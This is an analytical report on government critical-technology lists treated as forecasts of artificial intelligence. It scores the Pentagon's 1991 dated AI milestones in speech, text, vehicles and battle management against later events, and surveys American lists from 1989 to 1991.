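# Government critical-technology lists as forecasts of artificial intelligence

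## What critical-technology lists are and how to test them as forecasts

A critical-technology list is a government's list of technologies it considers important to its security or economy. The United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the European Union all have at least one, and artificial intelligence (AI) appears on nearly all of them. Many lists divide broad areas, such as AI or biotechnology, into subfields, such as "reinforcement learning". A list describes the present, but it is also partly a forecast, because a government that lists a technique and then bases funding or rules on it expects the technique to matter some years later. Once those years have passed, anyone can check whether it did.

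There are many lists to check. *How Nations Prioritize Critical Technologies*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, builds on a 2022 survey of 78 lists and adds 112 that appeared or changed after it. That count includes lists from investors and other private bodies as well as governments.

*A comparative overview of critical technology lists* (2026), by the German research-management agency DLR Projektträger, compares six jurisdictions and finds no shared definition of "critical". Some of the lists bind research organisations by law, while others only advise them. The definitions collected in *Critical Technology*, by the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, also differ in substance. Bruce Bimber and Steven Popper, writing for the RAND Corporation in 1994, define a critical technology as either the factor that holds back a particular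 application or a generic technology useful in many. The European Commission's defence and space department instead looks first for dependence, meaning that no supplier exists inside the EU and access from outside comes with restrictions. A technology that Europe makes in abundance could therefore be critical under the RAND definition but not under the Commission's. The Cambridge institute concludes that criticality depends partly on policy makers' objectives, which seems right. A list can therefore be wrong about the technology, or it can merely reflect aims that later changed.

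### Who compiles the lists, and what for

The first critical-technology lists covered militarily critical technologies, and economic competitiveness became a concern later, according to *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment* by the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), an American research pilot. Early American export policy aimed to keep high-technology goods from the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact and China.

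An export control requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, so a government must first decide which items to cover. It faces the same decision in investment screening, where it reviews inward or outward investments on security grounds. Congress tightened export controls and the screening of inward investment in 2018. Three years later, the Commerce Department had not finished its list of emerging and foundational technologies, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021) was looking for ways to speed up the work.

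Lists also steer research money. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which contains the newest American list, directs agencies to prioritize the listed areas when they share the cost of early and middle-stage development with companies. It also includes plans to restrict American investment in adversaries' AI and semiconductor industries and to work more closely with allies on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy.

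The mildest use of a critical-technology list is signalling. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources intends its *List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest* to guide investors, partner governments and students choosing a career, and rules out using it to regulate anything.

Governments also differ in how they compile their lists. The Council for Technological Sovereignty advises the German research ministry. Its *Focus on Critical Technologies* (2025) describes an established selection process in the United States and China, none that spans the ministries in Germany, and a steady stream of new and differing lists in the EU. By the council's count, the American list then had 103 subfields in 19 areas, while South Korea's had 12 technologies in total. The lists still overlap heavily, and AI is among the technologies they agree on most. This agreement is weaker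 evidence than it looks because officials can read one another's lists, so six governments that all name AI may not have made six independent judgements.

### How the American list of 2024 came about

The White House (2024) released an updated list of "critical and emerging technologies" on 12 February 2024. The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) describes how the list was made in more detail than most such documents. The council coordinates science policy across the federal government, and a subcommittee it set up in 2020 produced the list. One of the subcommittee's chairs came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the other from the National Security Council. Eighteen departments, agencies and offices sent experts, from the Department of Agriculture to the National Security Agency.

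The experts named subfields that their organisations had judged potentially critical to national security. The two White House bodies then coordinated the text into an interagency consensus on changes to the previous list, from 2022. The subcommittee is supposed to repeat this process at least every two years. The 2024 list has 18 areas, including AI, which has ten subfields. No entry includes a date, a probability or a reason.

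This kind of procedure makes it easier to add entries than to refuse them. For example, seven of the fourteen subfields under sensors each cover sensing for one sector: transportation, security, health, energy, manufacturing, buildings and the environment. These sectors seem to match the departments that helped draw up the list, and none of the seven subfields appears in the 2026 list. NNCTA says that past lists often did little more than reflect stakeholder interests. The National Academy of Engineering's *Technology Policy and Critical Technologies* (1991) raised a different problem with an earlier generation of American lists, which is that expert consensus may only record which technologies are in fashion.

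### The kinds of AI on the lists

The entries under AI changed as the field did. In the 1980s the leading commercial form of AI was the expert system, a program that applies rules written down from human specialists, such as "if the patient has this fever and that blood result, suspect this infection." In machine learning, a program instead improves from data, as when a filter learns to spot junk mail from thousands of messages that people have already sorted. Deep learning, which has dominated AI since about 2012, is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, in which each layer of simple arithmetic units works on the output of the layer before. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a score that rewards good results.

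A foundation model is a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text. "Generative AI" is the broader term for systems that produce text, images or sound. Agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. Some lists also include abilities, such as perception, language processing or planning, rather than methods.

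These categories are nested. Deep learning is part of machine learning, and today's foundation models are built with deep learning. So the ten AI subfields listed in 2024 were not ten separate predictions. ChatGPT alone, which OpenAI trained partly by reinforcement learning, would confirm five of them.

Dating a technology's arrival requires a marker event, a public event whose date is treated as the date of arrival. The table lists the most important marker events for AI.

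| Date | Marker event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2012 | A neural network from the University of Toronto wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up | Deep learning |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish "Attention Is All You Need", which introduces the transformer, the network design behind later language models | Transformers |
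| May 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model that can take on many tasks after seeing a few written examples | Foundation models |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public | Generative AI in mass use |
| Late 2026 | AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more | Agents |

The last row is a state of affairs rather than a single event, and any lead time that depends on it is correspondingly rough.

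### Four measures

Governments rarely check their own lists. DLR Projektträger found that few of the six jurisdictions' lists had systematic public monitoring. The four measures below are this report's own and have no official standing.

Coverage is the share of the technologies that later mattered which were on the list. Precision is the share of the listed technologies that came to matter. For example, if six of the ten entries on a hypothetical list come to matter, and the list omits two other technologies that also do, its precision is 6 out of 10, or 0.6, and its coverage is 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Lengthening a list tends to raise coverage but lower precision. If the compilers had added ten more entries, including one of the two missing technologies, coverage would have risen to 7 out of 8 (about 0.88) and precision would have fallen to 7 out of 20 (0.35). A list with 103 subfields should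 therefore do well on coverage, so its precision deserves closer examination.

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, did this kind of scoring for a magazine rather than a government. Funk took forty "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked between 2001 and 2005 and looked up the size of their markets, mostly as of 2015. Four had sales above $10 billion, and seven were too vague to judge. Eight technologies that the magazine never listed, including smartphones and cloud computing, also had sales above $10 billion. Excluding the seven vague picks, precision is 4 out of 33, or 0.12. Coverage is at most 4 out of 12, or 0.33, because Funk did not try to find every miss.

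Funk's data also show the risk of scoring a forecast too soon. The magazine had picked natural language processing in 2001. Funk found a market of only $1 billion to $5 billion, a middling result, but that was seven years before ChatGPT was released.

Lead time is the time from a technology's first appearance on a list to its marker event, and it is negative if the listing came later. The choice of marker can change the lead time a good deal. Foundation models first appeared by name on the White House list in February 2024, so their lead time is minus 14 months if the marker is ChatGPT and nearly minus four years if it is GPT-3. Private lists also lagged behind events. By SCSP's count, explicit mentions of AI rose from 11% of the technologies on American industry lists in 2022 to 29% on those published since.

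The fourth measure, error in dated forecasts, is the forecast year minus the actual year. A forecast of 2000 for something that arrived in 2005 has an error of minus five years, so a negative error means the forecaster was too hopeful. Most lists give no dates, so this measure can't be applied to them. The main exceptions are a Pentagon plan of 1991 and Japan's Delphi surveys, which go back to 1971. A Delphi survey asks experts the same questions at least twice and shows them the group's answers in between. The usual score for a Delphi survey is the realisation rate, the share of forecast developments that later judges say have fully or partly happened.

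A forecast's measured accuracy depends heavily on how strictly it is judged. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, drew 81 statements about the year 2020 from publications of the 1990s and asked ten senior US Army scientists whether each technology existed yet, with partial credit for half-right answers. The average score was 0.76. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that only two of nine attributes, the forecasting method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. As Kott and Perconti describe it, that study counted a forecast as right only if the event fell within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the forecast year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would count as right if the event happened between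 2014 and 2026. Under that rule, only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. Much of the gap between 0.76 and 0.14 probably comes from the difference in tests, since asking whether a technology exists by 2020 is a much easier test than asking whether it arrived around the forecast year.

Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about information technologies did better, averaging 0.87, than those about weapons, vehicles and armour, which averaged 0.65. AI belongs to the first group, so a respectable score for AI entries would not by itself show that the compilers had special insight. The study also has no figure for coverage. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps its most profound limitation, because a country that fails to foresee a technology may suffer as much as one that expects a technology that never arrives.

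### Three limits of the test

Broad entries can hardly fail as forecasts. It is hard to think of any course of events since 2012 in which "machine learning" would not have mattered. The National Academy of Engineering noted in 1991 that a plan to lead in every area on such broad lists amounts to a plan to lead in everything, and gives no guidance on where to spend. DLR Projektträger points out, however, that breadth wins political support and that very narrow entries can give a false impression of precision. The best remedy is to score subfields instead of areas, and to set aside any entry for which no outcome would have counted as a miss, much as Funk did with seven of the forty.

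A list can also help bring about the technologies it names. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that an authoritative economic forecast, once published, changes the activity it predicts and so makes itself wrong. Three later scholars replied that an accurate forecast is still possible in principle. Let f(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p. The forecaster needs a p for which f(p) = p, and such a p exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. The forecast would then be accurate, but its accuracy would not show how much foresight went into it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a prediction that alters its own target may be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, and lists could be either. Suppose a technology has a 40% chance of maturing if nobody lists it and a 70% chance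 if a listing brings in research money. Over many such entries, precision would be near 0.7, but the listings would have caused almost half of the successes. Export controls might have the opposite effect, slowing a technology in countries that cannot buy it.

Compilers may deny that they are forecasting. The National Science and Technology Council defines its technologies as "potentially significant" to national security and warns readers not to treat the list as a ranking of priorities for policy or funding. NNCTA holds that assessing critical technologies is not mainly about prediction, and that experts can foresee a technology's direction far more easily than its timing. Not all compilers deny it, however. When Australia published an earlier list of 63 technologies, Prime Minister Scott Morrison said that it included some that were not yet critical but were "expected to become so within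 the next decade", according to iTnews' *Australia reveals its critical technologies of national interest*.

Even when compilers do look ahead, they may not be aiming for accuracy. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. The White House strategy of 2026 justifies leadership in AI partly as protection against surprise, in case some system approaches human-level general intelligence. By that reasoning, a government can sensibly list a technology with a one-in-ten chance of mattering, but a list full of such entries would have very low precision. Coverage is also a flawed measure, because the same strategy describes its subfields as illustrations of each area rather than a complete set, so leaving out a technique does not amount to predicting that it will fail.

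## The Pentagon's dated AI forecasts of 1991

The Critical Technologies Plan, which the Department of Defense (1991) prepared for Congress, appeared on 1 May 1991 and covers 21 technologies. It gives dates for its forecasts, which makes them unusually easy to score. The entry for "Machine Intelligence and Robotics" contains 22 milestones, each with a target year between 1993 and 2005.

### The plans that came before

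The Pentagon had picked out AI as a promising technology ten years earlier. In 1981 a panel of the Defense Science Board, a body of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, looked for technologies that could make roughly a tenfold difference to American forces in the 1990s. The members rated each candidate high, moderate or low (9, 4 or 1 points) on nine kinds of opportunity and eight kinds of risk, then divided the opportunity total by the risk total. Supercomputers scored 52.5 ÷ 24.5, or about 2.1. The Defense Science Board's *1981 Summer Study Panel on Technology Base* (1981) puts machine intelligence seventh in its list of the 17 best candidates and recommends more money for it. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, their history of the programme that followed, give its rank as eighth. The score weighed promise against risk and did not predict when a technology would arrive.

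Dated forecasts began in 1983, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme to build "machine intelligence" for the armed forces. *Strategic Computing* (1983) describes three applications: a land vehicle that drives itself, a "pilot's associate" that takes over routine cockpit work and gives advice in combat, and a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, were to do much of the reasoning in all three applications. To find its way across country, the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rule applications a second. Expert systems of the time averaged about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

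DARPA's own managers disagreed about whether such a programme should have dated goals. According to Roland and Shiman, Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to fund general advances in computing and thought nobody could predict what they would lead to, or when. He liked to compare the work to the Lewis and Clark expedition, which could not have described the American West before crossing it. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to get the money from Congress and wanted specific applications with target dates. The published plan has both, so Cooper largely got his way. This matters when scoring the later forecasts, because a date in a document like this is partly a sales argument, and the official who chooses it has a reason to choose an early one.

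A second panel of the Defense Science Board reviewed the programme in 1984. Its report, *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), approved of the three applications but warned the Pentagon not to assume that anyone knew exactly how to do the vision, speech understanding or battlefield interpretation they required. A laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and 10,000 items of data and take a day to answer. In combat, the same kind of system might need 10,000 rules and 10 million items, and would have to answer within a second. Rules had until recently cost about $1,000 each to write, so at that rate 10,000 of them would cost $10 million, excluding hardware. The panel's members could not agree on how soon the applications would arrive, and they published their conflicting views in signed appendices.

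The Pentagon gave Congress its first annual list of critical technologies on 15 March 1989. Air Force Magazine's *The Twenty-Two Most Critical Technologies* reprints the list, which has "Machine intelligence/Robotics" fifth and describes the objective in one line, as putting human "intelligence" and actions into mechanical devices. The 1990 plan had 20 technologies in three groups. Air Force Magazine's *The Twenty Most Critical Technologies* (1990) shows AI in the middle group, "enabling technologies", with links to six of the Pentagon's twelve long-term goals. The 1991 plan came out two months after a White House panel's separate national list and covered milestones in more detail than either predecessor. The armed services, their laboratories, the Defense Science Board and three industry associations contributed to it, and many of them also stood to receive the money.

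### Seven fields, and neural networks

The Department of Defense defined machine intelligence as behaviour by a machine that people would recognise as intelligent in a human. It divided the subject into seven fields:

- image understanding, which meant recognising objects and terrain in pictures
- autonomous planning, or software that carries out complex actions under broad human guidance and copes with surprises
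- navigation by vehicles on land, in the air and under water
- speech and text processing, including translation
- machine learning
- knowledge representation and acquisition, which meant getting facts and rules out of experts and storing them in a form that programs could use
- adaptive manipulation and control, mainly of robot arms working near people

Five of the seven fields are abilities, such as seeing or finding a route. Machine learning and knowledge representation are methods, and in 1991 they were rivals to some extent, because a program that learns from data needs fewer rules from experts. The Pentagon clearly regarded expert systems as the mature technology. The entry describes them as already in routine use in medicine, electronic troubleshooting and financial analysis, and cites studies in which they cut maintenance labour by up to 30%. It describes automated learning for expert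 systems as still in its "infancy".

The entry also describes a problem with expert systems. The only conclusive way to check a set of rules was to test every case, which is impractical when there are many rules. For example, if a program's rules depend on 30 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and testing one per second would take 34 years.

Neural networks, on which nearly all of today's leading AI systems depend, were not among the seven fields or mentioned in any of the 22 milestones. They appear mostly in the pages on industry and foreign research. According to the entry, 15 to 20 start-ups had formed in the previous two years to exploit the technology. Their market was worth about $20 million, mostly from sales of hardware and software tools to researchers. The few existing products included an aid for deciding on mortgage applications, a device that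 read handwritten amounts on cheques, and a system for inspecting parts on an assembly line. Japan had made an optical chip with 32 artificial neurons. (The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had about 650,000.) The Pentagon was exploring neural networks as one of several ways to control machine tools.

This was a fair description of 1991. Neural networks could then do little that other methods could not do as well, and their $20 million market was tiny. The omission seems serious only because the plan covered the next ten to twenty years.

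### How the dates had moved since 1983

Several of the 1991 milestones were older goals with later dates. In 1983 DARPA had hoped to recognise sentences from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, by fiscal 1992. The 1991 target was 5,000 words by 1993. DARPA's 1983 plan had also called for a vision system that could carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by fiscal 1992, mainly for its self-driving vehicle. In 1991 the target year for autonomous vehicles was 2005. The goals are not identical, but the target was nine years away in 1983 and fourteen years away in 1991, after eight years of work. Similarly, the 1983 plan called for a system that could understand streams of written reports by fiscal 1993, while the 1991 plan set 2000 as the date for programs that could fill databases automatically from messages.

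This slippage probably reflects experience, since DARPA had by then tried to build the vehicle and the pilot's associate and knew better how hard they were. It could also be a bad sign, because a goal that is postponed by more than a year each year may never be reached.

### Scoring the milestones

The 1991 plan gives "target completion dates" for its milestones but rarely specifies what would count as completion. Whether and when most milestones were met therefore depends on how one reads them, so the table uses two readings. Under the generous reading, a milestone was met when someone first demonstrated the ability, even in a narrow setting or with some help. Under the strict reading, it was met when people could use the technology for its ordinary purpose, with every condition in the milestone satisfied. A minus sign before an error means that the technology came late.

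| Milestone | Target | First demonstration (error) | Ordinary use (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recognition of continuous speech from any speaker, 5,000 words | 1993 | DARPA's tests on newspaper sentences, 1993 (0) | Google's voice search on the iPhone, 2008 (−15) |
| Speech understanding for solving problems in a narrow subject | 1995 | DARPA's tests on air-travel questions, 1994 (+1) | MIT's public telephone line for weather reports, 1997 (−2) |
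| The same speech recognition with unlimited vocabulary | 1998 | Dragon NaturallySpeaking dictation software, 1997 (+1) | Google's voice search, 2008 (−10) |
| Multilingual speech understanding | 2000 | Germany's Verbmobil project, 2000 (0) | Voice conversations with ChatGPT, 2023 (−23) |
| Accurate routing and retrieval of documents | 1996 | AltaVista web search, 1995 (+1) | Google web search, 1998 (−2) |
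| Semi-automatic filling of databases from messages | 1996 | Pentagon-sponsored tests on news reports, 1995 (+1) | No clear event |
| Automatic filling of databases from messages | 2000 | Language models that return data in a set format, 2023 (−23) | The same, 2023 (−23) |
| Machine-aided translation | 1998 | In use before 1991 | In use before 1991 |
| AI support for logistics, simulation and diagnostics | 1995 | In use by 1991 | In use by 1991 |
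| Semi-autonomous systems | 2000 | In use before 1991 | In use before 1991 |
| Pilot's Associate | 2000 | US Army flight trials in an Apache helicopter, 1999 (+1) | Not in regular service by 2000 |
| Battlefield management | 2005 | Blue Force Tracker in Iraq, 2003 (+2) | Not in service by 2005 in the form that DARPA had described |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2005 | DARPA's desert race, 2005 (0) | Waymo's driverless taxis open to the public in Phoenix, 2020 (−15) |
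| Automated sentries | 2005 | South Korea's sentry gun, 2006 (−1) | Trials on the border with North Korea, 2010 (−5) |

Three of these fourteen milestones were almost certain to be met. The US Air Force had used the Systran program to translate Russian since 1970, so "machine-aided" translation was two decades old. In 1983 DARPA had listed cruise missiles among its examples of autonomous systems, some of which were already useful. A planning program called DART helped organise transport for the Gulf War in 1991, four years before the target date for AI support in logistics.

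Of the other eleven, nine arrived on time under the generous reading. Only ten can be judged under the strict reading, and none of those arrived on time. Eight of the ten have a date for ordinary use, and their median delay was more than twelve years. None of them would count as on time even with the 30% tolerance that Fye and colleagues allowed. The choice of marker events is debatable, and a different choice would move some errors by several years, but the gap between the two readings is too large to come from that. The Pentagon was much better at predicting when someone would first demonstrate a technology than when people would be able to rely on it.

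The table omits eight milestones. Six are too vague to have been proved wrong. For example, nearly any program with adjustable menus would satisfy the forecast of "adaptive interfaces" by 1995. The other five cover language training, repair and handling systems, AI simulation, robotic vehicle networking and "generic algorithms" for military analysis. The seventh, "reliable" associative memory and sensor-based learning by 2000, could be a hit or a miss depending on how one defines "reliable". The eighth, AI for autonomous weapons and vehicles by 2005, mostly repeats the vehicle milestone.

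### Speech and text

The speech forecasts were the most precise in the entry and, under the generous reading, the most accurate. In DARPA's 1993 tests, programs transcribed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* read aloud by speakers new to the system. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the best programs got about one word in twenty wrong. The milestone required programs to keep up with the speaker, which the tests did not, but some laboratories had recognisers with vocabularies of this size running in real time at about the same date.

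The 1998 target for unlimited vocabulary is harder to judge. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which went on sale in 1997, let people dictate in continuous speech. It had about 23,000 words active at a time, and users could add more. But new users first had to read a text aloud so that the program could adjust to their voice, and the milestone was for a system that worked for any speaker. Depending on how much weight one gives that condition, the forecast was either a year too cautious or ten years too hopeful. Because the condition was explicit and was the hard part, I would call the forecast a miss, though a respectable one.

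Multilingual speech understanding shows the same pattern. Verbmobil, which the German government funded from 1993 to 2000, could translate spoken conversations between German, English and Japanese speakers who were arranging meetings or trips. It was of little use for other subjects. The Pentagon's 1995 milestone for speech understanding is limited to "constrained domains", but the one for 2000 is not, so the Pentagon apparently expected the restriction to disappear in five years, but it lasted until the 2020s.

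The clearest failure is the automatic filling of databases from text. The Pentagon tested this in a series of competitions called the Message Understanding Conferences, in which programs read news reports and filled in forms about the events in them, such as who had attacked whom, where and with what weapon. By 1995 the programs were very good at picking out the names of people, places and organisations. That is enough to help a human clerk, so the semi-automatic version of the milestone arrived in time. Combining the names into a correct account of an event was much harder. In the last of these conferences, in 1998, the best program scored about 0.5 on a measure that combines precision and coverage, where 1 is perfect. A database filled in that way would have had too many errors and gaps for an intelligence officer to rely on. The task became routine only with large language models. In June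 2023 OpenAI gave developers a way to make its models return information in a fixed format, and advertised extracting data from text as one of the uses.

### The pilot's associate and battle management

The summary of the 1991 plan describes the Pilot's Associate as a decision aid that would significantly reduce the information load on military pilots by the turn of the century. The Army flew an assistant of this kind in an Apache attack helicopter in the late 1990s, and the trials went well enough to show that the idea was sound. But a few test flights do not meet the plan's description, and pilots in ordinary squadrons did not have such an assistant in 2000, so the forecast failed as worded.

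The 1991 forecasts give a date for "battlefield management" without defining it, but DARPA's 1983 plan describes such a system. It was to suggest what the enemy intended, rank the possibilities and explain the ranking. It would then propose courses of action, simulate their outcomes and write the operation plan for whichever one the commander chose. Blue Force Tracker, which American troops used during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, showed the positions of friendly units on a digital map and carried messages between them. It helped commanders greatly, but it relied on radios and satellite navigation and did none of the reasoning DARPA had described, so it should not count as a success for the AI forecast.

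### The desert races

DARPA's two desert races for driverless vehicles are an unusually good marker of progress in autonomous vehicles. The first, on 13 March 2004, had a $1 million prize and a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles before it got stuck. DARPA doubled the prize and repeated the race over 132 miles on 8 October 2005, and five vehicles finished. Stanford University's entry, a modified Volkswagen called Stanley, won in just under seven hours, at an average of about 19 miles an hour.

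The forecast would have looked hopeless in the summer of 2004, but fifteen months later it had come true, in the year the Pentagon had named. The winning drive also compares well with the older goal. In 1983 DARPA had imagined a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h. Stanley covered 212 km, though it averaged only about 31 km/h.

How far the race fulfilled the forecast again depends on the wording. The milestone list gives "autonomous vehicles" and "AI for autonomous weapons and vehicles", both for 2005. The plan's summary is more specific, and says that the Pentagon "will demonstrate" AI for autonomous weapons and vehicles by that year. The race did demonstrate it for vehicles, but under limited conditions. The organisers gave each team a detailed route as a series of satellite coordinates shortly before the start, and the vehicles only had to complete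 it, with no traffic and no enemy. The plan's separate table of objectives forecast much wider autonomous operation of unmanned ground vehicles by 2006, but the Army had nothing of the kind in service. Congress had meanwhile passed a law in 2000 setting a goal that a third of the Army's operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, which the Army missed by a wide margin.

DARPA also organised the race and paid the prize, so it helped bring about the event the Pentagon had forecast. The 2005 date would be stronger evidence of foresight if, say, a car company had held the race without the Pentagon's help.

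The plan's forecasts for civilian use were more cautious. It predicted that driverless outdoor machines would come at the end of a long evolution, in which small aids that eased a human operator's work would sell first. This is roughly what happened. Adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automatic braking all reached ordinary drivers before driverless taxis did.

The forecast for sentries was off by only a year if judged by the machine gun with automatic target detection that South Korea presented in 2006. Here too, the label leaves open the important question of whether the sentry may fire without a human decision. The South Korean developers said that a person would give the order. If the label in the 1991 plan referred to a robot that patrols and raises the alarm, the forecast was right, because the US Army was already testing such robots at its depots before 2005.

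### Where the money was to go

The 1991 plan has a budget for each technology. Air Force Magazine's *Funding for Critical Technologies* (1991) reprints the figures, which are in millions of dollars and not adjusted for inflation. The fiscal 1991 amount is an actual budget, and the rest are requests.

| Fiscal year | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
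| Machine intelligence and robotics | 162 | 146 | 142 | 145 | 144 | 144 | 143 |
| High-performance computing | 108 | 172 | 219 | 273 | 301 | 349 | 350 |

The Pentagon planned to cut machine intelligence funding by 12% between 1991 and 1997, to $143 million, while more than tripling funding for high-performance computing. With inflation at 3% a year, that $143 million would be worth about $120 million in 1991 dollars, making the real cut closer to a quarter. Machine intelligence's share of spending on all the critical technologies would fall from 4.4% to 3.5%, while high-performance computing's share would rise from 2.9% to 8.5%.

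Two details soften the contrast a little. The Pentagon had requested only $116 million for machine intelligence in 1991 and ended up with $162 million, so its later requests were still higher than its original one. The figures are also rough. According to a note in the plan, most research programmes involve several technologies, and how many dollars to count towards each is a matter of judgement. Work on recognising targets in images, for instance, comes under signal and image processing, which had a larger budget than machine intelligence.

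Still, the direction is clear enough, and it can seem shrewd because the AI of the 2010s and 2020s has depended so heavily on computing power. The Pentagon accurately forecast machines capable of a trillion operations a second by 1996. In December of that year, a computer that Intel had built for Sandia National Laboratories became the first to pass a trillion arithmetic operations a second on a standard test. The plan also states that machine intelligence would increasingly depend on parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at once. This kind of computing later made it practical to train large neural networks.

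There are reasons not to give the Pentagon too much credit. It justified the spending mainly by simulation, weapons, battle management and scientific modelling. When it connected fast computers with AI, it had in mind machines that could react quickly enough on a battlefield, and it did not mention using the same computers to train a program on enormous amounts of data. The decisive hardware did not come from supercomputer programmes either. The University of Toronto team that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 trained its network on two graphics cards designed for video games. Each card cost about $500 and could perform more than a trillion operations a second, as much as the supercomputer that the Pentagon had wanted for 1996. The team also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which researchers had collected from the web, and the 1991 budget included no money for anything comparable.

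In 1984, a Defense Science Board panel had taken a different view of the bottleneck. It thought that the techniques of machine intelligence were the slowest part of the work, and that people were wrong to blame hardware speed. But it added that computers 1,000 to 10,000 times faster would give researchers a reason to improve the techniques. This seems to me the best short account in these documents of what later happened. Neural networks had existed for decades, but they became worth improving once hardware could run large ones, and the improvements then came quickly. On this view, the Pentagon was right to put more money into computing, but it could have spent a small part of the increase on the learning methods that would eventually use that computing power.

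### Right goals, wrong methods?

Many of the 1991 goals describe products that people now use every day: dictation, translation, search, programs that turn letters into database entries, and self-driving cars. The entry presents expert systems and other "knowledge-based" programs as the most promising methods, but most of the successes came from other methods.

Speech recognition shows the difference well. A rule-based recogniser would contain statements from phonetics experts about which patterns of sound make up which words. The successful programs of the 1990s worked with probabilities instead. Given a recording A, they looked for the sequence of words W that makes the product

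P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that someone who says W would produce the sound A, and the program estimates it from many hours of recorded speech. The second is the probability that anyone would say W in the first place, which it estimates from large collections of text. "Two tanks" and "too tanks" sound the same, so the first factor cannot separate them. The second can, because "two tanks" is far more common. No expert has to write a rule about it.

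DARPA was already paying for speech research when the 1991 plan came out, and it had set up common tests so that laboratories could compare their results. That probably explains why the speech milestones were so accurate. Forecasters could extend a curve of falling error rates by a few years. There was no such curve for understanding a message or managing a battle, and those forecasts were much less accurate.

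Stanley, the car that won the 2005 race, also relied on learning. Its laser scanners could find level ground only a short distance ahead, which was not far enough for driving fast. Its software recorded how the safe ground near the car looked to the camera and searched the picture for similar ground farther away. It kept updating that record as the desert changed from gravel to sand. DARPA had planned in 1983 to use thousands of hand-written rules for navigation instead.

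The Pentagon's error was one of emphasis, and almost everyone in the field shared it. It did not ignore machine learning, which was one of the seven fields. In the late 1980s DARPA had funded a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon that learned to steer a van by watching a human driver. Programs that reason with explicit knowledge also had successes, including DART, and Stanley's software contained a great deal of ordinary hand-written code.

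The device for reading cheques is the best example of the evidence available to the Pentagon in 1991. The Pentagon knew that neural networks could do this, but its plan listed it as a minor commercial application. The plan set no milestones for neural networks or for image understanding, the field in which they would first prove their value. During the 1990s, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed neural networks that read handwritten digits, and by the end of the decade machines using them were reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had the same basic design on a much larger scale.

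The goals held up better than the methods because most of the entry describes abilities. A speech recognition milestone can be met whichever technique succeeds, but a milestone such as "expert systems with 100,000 rules" would have failed along with expert systems. A government that wants its list to look accurate later should therefore list abilities. Such a list is less helpful to the officials who spend the money, because they fund particular methods in particular laboratories. Anyone who relied on the 1991 entry to choose among methods would have had little reason to pick neural networks.

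## What American lists from 1991 to 2013 were used for

The Pentagon's 1991 plan covered only technologies that mattered for defence. Congress also wanted a national list, so on 29 November 1989 it created the National Critical Technologies Panel, which had to report every two years. According to *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the United States Code that contained them, the panel's rules expired on 31 December 2000. Three lists appeared before then, in 1991, 1993 and 1995.

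### The first national list

The panel had 13 members. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy chose nine of them, and an associate director of that office took the chair. As GAO's *Foreign Technology* (1992) describes, some members came from federal agencies such as NASA and others from employers such as AT&T Bell Laboratories and MIT. (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

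The panel published its list of 22 technologies in March 1991. According to the National Academies Press' *Critical Technologies Reports*, a White House spokeswoman said that the list did not represent the Bush administration's position, and printed copies carried a disclaimer that the views were the panel's own. The panel gave most weight to technologies that could enter products, factories or weapons within 10 to 15 years. Five of the entries are materials, including one for ceramics, but there is no entry for AI. The nearest entries are "software" and "intelligent processing equipment", a category of factory machinery.

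Other American lists of the time did include AI. The Commerce Department named it among 12 "emerging technologies" that it expected to bring large economic benefits by 2000. The Scientist's *The Emerging Technologies* reprints that list with examples, placing expert systems under AI but neural networks under high-performance computing. The National Academies Press' *Comparison of Technology Lists* shows neural networks under AI on an Army list and under signal and image processing in the Pentagon's 1991 plan. The plan's AI entry set no milestones for neural networks.

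| List | Where AI appears | Where neural networks appear |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, spring 1990 | "Artificial intelligence", under manufacturing | High-performance computing |
| Army, November 1990 | "Artificial intelligence", one of 13 technologies | Artificial intelligence |
| National Critical Technologies Panel, March 1991 | No entry | No entry |
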